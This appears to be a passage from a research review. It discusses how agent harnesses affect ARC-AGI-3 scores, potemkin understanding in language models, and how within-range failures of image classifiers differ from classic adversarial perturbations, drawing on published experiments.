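These settings mostly pass the controls. They don't contain the solution to any game, and most of what they preserve is the model's own work. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction in a statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. Human players also remember their earlier thoughts between moves, so the comparison that Firestone worried about is arguably fairer with the adapter.

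TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view. It notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It argues that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. A better argument for this view is that the Standard harness allows memory, since the model can write down anything. Choosing what to write down is a skill, and Astra's lower score may show that it does this imperfectly. ARC Prize holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

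The harness probably doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings on the public games, which are easier than the held-out games Astra played. The adapter seems to bring out an ability that Astra has and Sol mostly lacks. Astra's failures on the Standard harness therefore look mainly like unused game-playing ability, along with a real weakness in keeping notes.

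Other harnesses clearly bring in outside help. The ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, whatever model is attached. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. One raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The high score shows that the model could read the screen and send valid actions, so neither caused its original 0% there. But the strategy that raised the score came from people and didn't work on the other game.

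In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that falls between these cases. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks the program by replaying the whole history of the game, uses it to search for a plan, and carries out that plan until a prediction fails. Across four set-ups with three base models, scores on the public games were 1.2% to 20.2% with the basic harness and 86.1% to 99.2% with this one. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models don't lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments.

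Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the harness to test which abilities it adds. On the ten longest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness and 59.2% without the planning tools. In one level, the model worked out the rules by itself, and its program passed all 252 checks against the history. But it needed 233 actions to finish without the search tool and 65 with it, so the search algorithm supplied much of the efficiency. These results all come from public games, which the ARC Prize Foundation excludes from its official leaderboard because designers can adapt a harness to them. Zeng and colleagues partly address that concern with other benchmarks. On 21 games with hidden rules, Astra won 11, 16 and 19 at medium, high and maximum effort with a basic harness, and 19, 20 and 21 with Schema.

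### How much a harness matters in general

*MedicalHarness* (2026) offers a way to divide the credit. Its testers run every model on every harness, then split the variation in scores into a part due to the model, $SS_M$, a part due to the harness, $SS_H$, a part due to how well particular pairs suit each other, $SS_{MH}$, and differences between repeated runs. The harness share is

$$\frac{SS_H+SS_{MH}}{SS_T},$$

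where $SS_T$ is the total. One can apply this to the scores that Zeng and colleagues give for Schema and for the companies' own coding harnesses, leaving out repeated runs. The harness share is about 92%.

The harness has a far smaller effect on coding tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. In a comparison across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. But the harness sometimes matters more in coding. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one coding benchmark under two harnesses, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that a change of harness can reverse the ranking of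 models.

The share depends on what testers compare. Schema was built for unknown environments and the other harnesses behind the 92% figure weren't, while all of the models were strong. Adding a weak model would raise the model's share without changing anything about the others. A large harness share therefore means that failures depend on the set-up, but testers still have to look inside the harness to see whether it supplied the missing ability.

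### Successes that may be shallow

So far, success near a failure has counted as evidence of ability, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) dispute that inference in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can almost always recognise one. A *keystone* is their term for a minimal set of questions that only a person who understands the concept would answer correctly. A model that answers the keystone correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere has *potemkin understanding*. On this view, the engineer's classifier may be right at 40 degrees because some cue happens to work there, in which case it has no general ability to use at 43.

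They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it, and equally often at editing one. They also got about 27% of answers wrong when classifying examples, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

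The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify what they had produced. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a slant rhyme should still classify its own examples as slant rhymes. On the same scale, disagreement between the two answers averaged 0.22, or about 11% of cases, and reached 0.64 for GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign of conflicting versions of the same concept.

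They answer two objections. The first is that defining a concept is too weak a test of understanding it. In response, they also required several correct classifications, but success on ten further questions improved only modestly. The second is that people might fail these tasks too. They respond with examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than giving people the same test. Many students can define iambic pentameter and still write lines that don't scan, so part of the 40% may reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

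Defining a term and using it are also quite different tasks, whereas the same mug at 40 and 43 degrees is almost the same input. The result is a reason not to infer one skill from another, but it is less direct evidence about similar inputs that require the same skill.

The study's reasoning models don't settle whether the ability is missing or unused. If the models failed because they weren't using an ability that longer reasoning could bring out, DeepSeek-R1 should have clearly beaten DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but answers without a long chain of reasoning. R1 was somewhat better at classifying, no better at producing examples, and worse at editing, with a failure rate of 0.52 compared with 0.36 for V3. It contradicted itself less often, at a rate of 0.04 compared with 0.13. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

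A more recent case also suggests shallow success. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Guanghan Ning then tested it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where it improved far less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the same genre of games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Testing only puzzles with common mechanics would have suggested a more general ability than Opus 5 showed in the less familiar game.

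## What do these failures reveal that classic adversarial perturbations do not?

If the engineer trains on ten times as many photographs, errors like the one at 43 degrees should become harder to find, but faint pixel noise may fool her classifier as easily as before. Stutz and colleagues found this difference in experiments on small images. They concluded that within-range failures are errors of *generalization*, applying what a model learned from training examples to new examples of the same kind. They considered resistance to classic perturbations a mostly separate matter. Later work supports much of this division but has also found links between the two.

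### What changes with more training data

Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 images, five for each size. They used the FONTS letters, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and checked the results on faces. They attacked each network with a classic attack, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a within-range attack, which changed only the latent code. Both used the gradient search described earlier.

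As the training sets grew, the test error fell and the within-range attack succeeded less often, but the classic attack's success rate barely changed. Test error and the within-range attack's success rate fell closely together for letters and digits, and less closely for clothing. The researchers think this is because the generator's clothing images were too unlike real errors.

That last result could be misleading because the attack was so strong. A change of 0.3 is almost a third of the way from black to white, so the attack might succeed on nearly every image whatever the training set. The success rate would then barely change even if robustness did. Stutz and colleagues partly rule this out. On faces, they also measured the average size of the perturbation and reached the same conclusion. They reached it again with a different attack that succeeded less often.

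The researchers also measured the direction of the classic perturbations. On FONTS, the noise moved images straight off the data manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold for handwritten digits, so they approximated it near each image by a flat surface through the image's 50 nearest neighbours. The perturbation again pointed away from the surface almost at a right angle. But a random change to a 784-pixel picture would do nearly the same, because on average only 50/784 of its squared length, about 6%, would lie along a 50-dimensional surface. So the angle alone doesn't prove that an attack works because it leaves the range, though it does suggest that the directions in which a classifier is easiest to fool have little to do with how real digits vary.

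Within-range failures are generalization errors almost by definition, since they are wrong answers on inputs that the distribution can produce. But robustness within the range is not the same thing as generalization. A search can succeed from nearly every starting point even when the test error is very low, as in the examples of the engineer's sixty failure ranges and the two boxes that Madan and colleagues used. Stutz and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their training data, and note that other architectures or training methods can behave differently, so a tester can't infer one network's attack rate from another's test error. The evidence also comes from small images and mostly approximate manifolds.

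### Predictive features that people cannot see

More data may not help against classic perturbations if they exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this explanation. They define a *feature* as any number $g(x)$ computed from an image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

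$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,g(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still points to the right label on average after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0 .$$

A fragile feature ("non-robust" in the paper) meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the glaze on the engineer's jugs leaves a grain in the photographs too faint for people to notice. Ordinary training teaches the classifier to use the grain, and more photographs don't correct this because the grain does predict "jug". An attacker can then change the classifier's answer by adding the same grain to a picture of a mug.

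Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by deliberately mislabelling a training set.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier output it.
3. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label. A picture that people still see as a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

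The targets were chosen either at random or by a fixed rule, for example labeling every dog a "cat" and every cat a "frog". The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
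| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed targets are better evidence than the random targets, although the random targets gave higher accuracy. With random targets, the perturbation can slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's measurement of a small amount of accuracy from this effect. With fixed targets, a classifier that learned the visible shapes would label the test dogs as cats and score near zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from real information about the classes that the perturbations added.

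This would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set.

Some classic perturbations don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't carry over to other networks and that a new classifier can't learn anything useful from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment. It calls perturbations that don't directly use fragile features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

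If a perturbation uses a fragile feature, the classifier is doing what it was trained to do. The picture contains the grain that the classifier learned to associate with jugs, and "jug" is a mistake only according to a person's idea of what should matter. Misclassifying the mug at 43 degrees is an error even by the classifier's own training objective, because the engineer's procedure produced both the picture and its label. A within-range failure therefore shows that the model has not fully learned the task it was given, while a classic perturbation may show that the task defined by the data differs from the one people intended.

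Fragile features could cause some within-range failures too. If the grain appears on 95% of jugs and 5% of mugs, a classifier that relies on it too much will mistake some ordinary mugs for jugs. The relabelling experiment used only pixel perturbations, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

### A link to errors in random noise

The division looks less sharp if classic perturbations also follow from ordinary test errors, measured on different images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that they do. Take a photograph, add bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and suppose the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies. If the boundary between its answers is flat near the photograph, the distance to the nearest error is

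$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with $\Phi^{-1}$ as in the calculation for spheres. For $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.23. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away from the original. A classifier that errs on one in a hundred heavily noisy copies therefore has an error about 24 times closer than those copies are.

Ford and colleagues compared this formula with the nearest errors they could find for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most images fell close to the predicted line. In one example, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat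 at that distance, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri", so unless it makes that many errors, the boundary is not flat in that direction. The formula seems to predict the usual scale of the distances well, but the nearest error can be much closer than it predicts.

Noisy photographs are outside the engineer's range if her camera produces clean ones. If she decides that the classifier must also work in dim light, where pictures are grainy, errors on grainy pictures become within-range failures. Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary and shows that, for any model, at least half of the noisy copies of a photograph lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Adding a tiny worst-case change to a grainy picture usually leaves it looking like any other grainy picture, so a small pixel perturbation can be a within-range adversarial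 input once the range includes grainy pictures.

Testing on noisy images is also an easy way to check a claimed defence. Some published defences left the errors in place and only made the loss too flat for gradient-based attacks to find them. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet and found that none improved accuracy on noisy images. However, a defence that works against small perturbations can also fail this check, as did one handwritten-digit network trained by Mądry and colleagues.

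### When is an error excusable?

A more direct comparison needs a task with an exactly known manifold and almost unlimited data. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks to tell whether a curve drawn in a 60-by-60-pixel picture crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a latent code and computes the correct answer, so it can relabel any altered curve. A ResNet-34 trained on about 66 million pictures, with none repeated, reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. Accuracy was 97.95% with about 2 million training pictures and 89.35% with about 33,000.

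To measure how difficult the network's errors were, the researchers estimated how far each curve's code was from one with the opposite correct answer. Among ordinary curves, 6% were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the curves the network got wrong. These curves tend to have crossings that a person could also miss.

An attack on the latent codes lowered accuracy to 94.8% at worst, causing errors on roughly 4% of the curves the network had handled correctly. A barely visible pixel attack lowered accuracy to 12.86%. The latent attack's errors were mostly on ambiguous-looking curves, which were closer than usual to the point where the correct answer changes. The pixel attack could change the network's answer on almost any curve, including ones with large, obvious loops.

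The 4% is far below the attack rates of 45% to 86% that Madan and colleagues found by moving a camera around rendered objects. Their networks were much less accurate and were trained on far fewer images, so the difference fits the view that within-range failures become rarer as a model learns its task. Some of the 4% may not count as within-range failures, which require a clear correct answer. But the latent attack may also have missed some failures. It pushed the network towards the opposite answer, and over longer distances the correct answer often changed too, which made the network right again. A search that looked at every step for disagreement between the network's answer and the correct one might have found more.

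Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on pictures with random pixel noise added. The same pixel attack then lowered accuracy only to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were about as close to a change in the correct answer as ordinary mistakes were. Adding the noise had effectively widened the training range to include pictures like the attacked ones. The noise was typically 32 times as large as the attack, so almost clean pictures were in the support of the new training distribution but not in its typical region, yet training on noise still helped on them.

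Results at a higher resolution support the original division. With 120-by-120-pixel images, ordinary test accuracy rose to 99.59% and the worst latent attack lowered it only to 98.62%, but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. After noise training, an attack with the same change per pixel as before lowered accuracy to 88.52%, so noise training was slightly less effective than at the lower resolution.

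Kindermans and Staats doubt that noise training would work as well on natural photographs. Ford and colleagues found that it helped less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Photographs can also have several defensible labels, while the program gives every curve only one. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a network can learn under nearly ideal conditions, but weaker evidence about classifiers in use.

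### Attacks that must preserve the true answer

In the curve experiment, a long enough move could change the correct answer. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) studies how much of a model's apparent vulnerability comes from perturbations that change the correct answer, using classifiers simple enough to analyse exactly. The true label is the sign of a weighted sum $w_\star\cdot x$, and the trained classifier outputs the sign of its own weighted sum $\hat w\cdot x$.

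A *consistent* attack has to change the classifier's output while leaving the true sum unchanged, which means that $w_\star\cdot\delta=0$. Only the part of $\hat w$ at right angles to $w_\star$, written $\hat w_\perp$, responds to such a change. If the perturbation can have any direction but a length of at most $\epsilon$, the conditions for an attack to exist are

$$\text{consistent: }\epsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|\ge|\hat w\cdot x|,\qquad\text{unrestricted: }\epsilon\,\|\hat w\|\ge|\hat w\cdot x| .$$

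If the learned weights are 30 degrees away from the true ones, a consistent attack must be twice as large as an unrestricted one. At 6 degrees, it must be nearly ten times as large. At zero degrees, there are no consistent attacks because the classifier follows the true rule. An unrestricted perturbation can still change the classifier's answer by moving the input across the true boundary, but the new answer is correct. The usual robust error still counts this as a failure because it compares the new answer with the original label.

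The paper therefore defines a *consistent robust error* that allows only label-preserving perturbations:

$$E=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;w_\star\cdot\delta=0}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big].$$

Here $\hat y$ is the classifier's output, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when that output is wrong and 0 otherwise. This measure includes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. A third measure, the *consistent boundary error*, excludes them, so it is closer to an attack rate.

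More training data lowered all three measures, but the consistent robust error fell faster than the usual one. The usual robust error also counts errors on unattacked inputs, while Stutz and colleagues measured attacks only on images that the network got right, so its fall need not contradict their finding. Data can't remove consistent attacks completely in this setting, because if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even the best possible method leaves some angle between the learned and true weights.

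The researchers also studied *overparameterization*, here meaning that the classifier has many more input features, and so more weights, than the problem needs. In this version, the true label depends on hidden variables, and the classifier sees noisy measurements of them. The attacker changes the hidden variables, much as in a latent search. As the researchers added features over a moderate range, the consistent robust error fell, while the boundary error stayed about the same or rose slightly. With extremely many features, both trends reversed.

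The reversal of the boundary error may not be an improvement. The difference between the two consistent measures is the ordinary test error, which the paper's formulas imply rises towards 50%, the rate for guessing, as the number of features grows without limit. An attack then has fewer correct answers to overturn. Whether larger models count as more or less robust therefore depends on the measure used and how large the models are. A small trained neural network showed similar trends on the same artificial data, but the exact results apply only to linear classifiers with bell-curve data.

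### What retraining can fix

A natural remedy for within-range failures is to add failures found by a search to the training set. Madan and colleagues tried this on the two boxes with 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 failures to 100,000 ordinary points. After retraining, the attack rate was still 100%. They had expected this because the added points come from the same range, so they only make the training set slightly larger, and it remains far smaller than the size at which networks became robust.

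The training schedule may also have affected the results. Madan and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through its data, in batches of up to 64,000 points. A network trained on 120,000 points therefore received only about 200 weight updates, compared with about 15,700 for one trained on 10 million. Because the larger sets that made some networks robust also meant more updates, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra data. The researchers also added the failures only once, and another search could find new ones.

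Stutz and colleagues instead searched for new failures throughout training. They chose the weights $w$ of the classifier $f_w$ by solving

$$\min_w\;\sum_n\;\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f_w(\operatorname{dec}(z_n+\zeta)),\,y_n\big),$$

so the network learned from the hardest version of each training image that the search could reach through its latent code $z_n$. This lowered the test error on FONTS significantly, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller for handwritten digits and faded for clothing, where the generator was less accurate. Searching over known transformations, such as shifts and rotations, restored the gain and worked better than applying the same transformations at random.

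This doesn't contradict the result for the boxes, because Stutz and colleagues report lower test error, while Madan and colleagues measure the attack rate. The lower test error may be enough for the engineer, whose customers won't search for bad angles.

When Stutz and colleagues trained on classic perturbations, they needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many FONTS images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. They suggest this is because the network has to learn to handle noise patterns as well as the actual task. Combining both kinds of adversarial training improved accuracy but gave up some resistance to pixel noise.

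A remedy for classic perturbations can make a model less accurate on pictures its users consider ordinary. Ford and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-case perturbations did better than a normally trained network on noisy and blurred pictures. But under the most severe change of contrast, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the normally trained network. Training an ImageNet network on random noise raised its accuracy on noisy pictures from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy on foggy pictures, which a classifier in a car would have to handle, from 60.0% to 54.0%.

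### The two kinds of failure compared

| | Within-range failure | Classic perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Is an attacker needed? | No, ordinary use can produce the input, though perhaps very rarely | Usually, although much larger random noise can cause related errors |
| What does the error say about the model? | It gets its task wrong on an input it should handle | It relies on fragile features, or its particular weights have a blind spot |
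| What does more data do? | Makes failures rarer, but inputs with many dimensions may need an enormous amount | Changed little for ordinary training on small images |
| What is the remedy? | More data, or training on the hardest realistic versions of each input | Training on worst-case perturbations or noise, which can require more data or lower accuracy on other inputs |
| What is the main measurement problem? | Checking that the input is in the range and has kept its label | Telling whether the model is robust or the attack is too weak |
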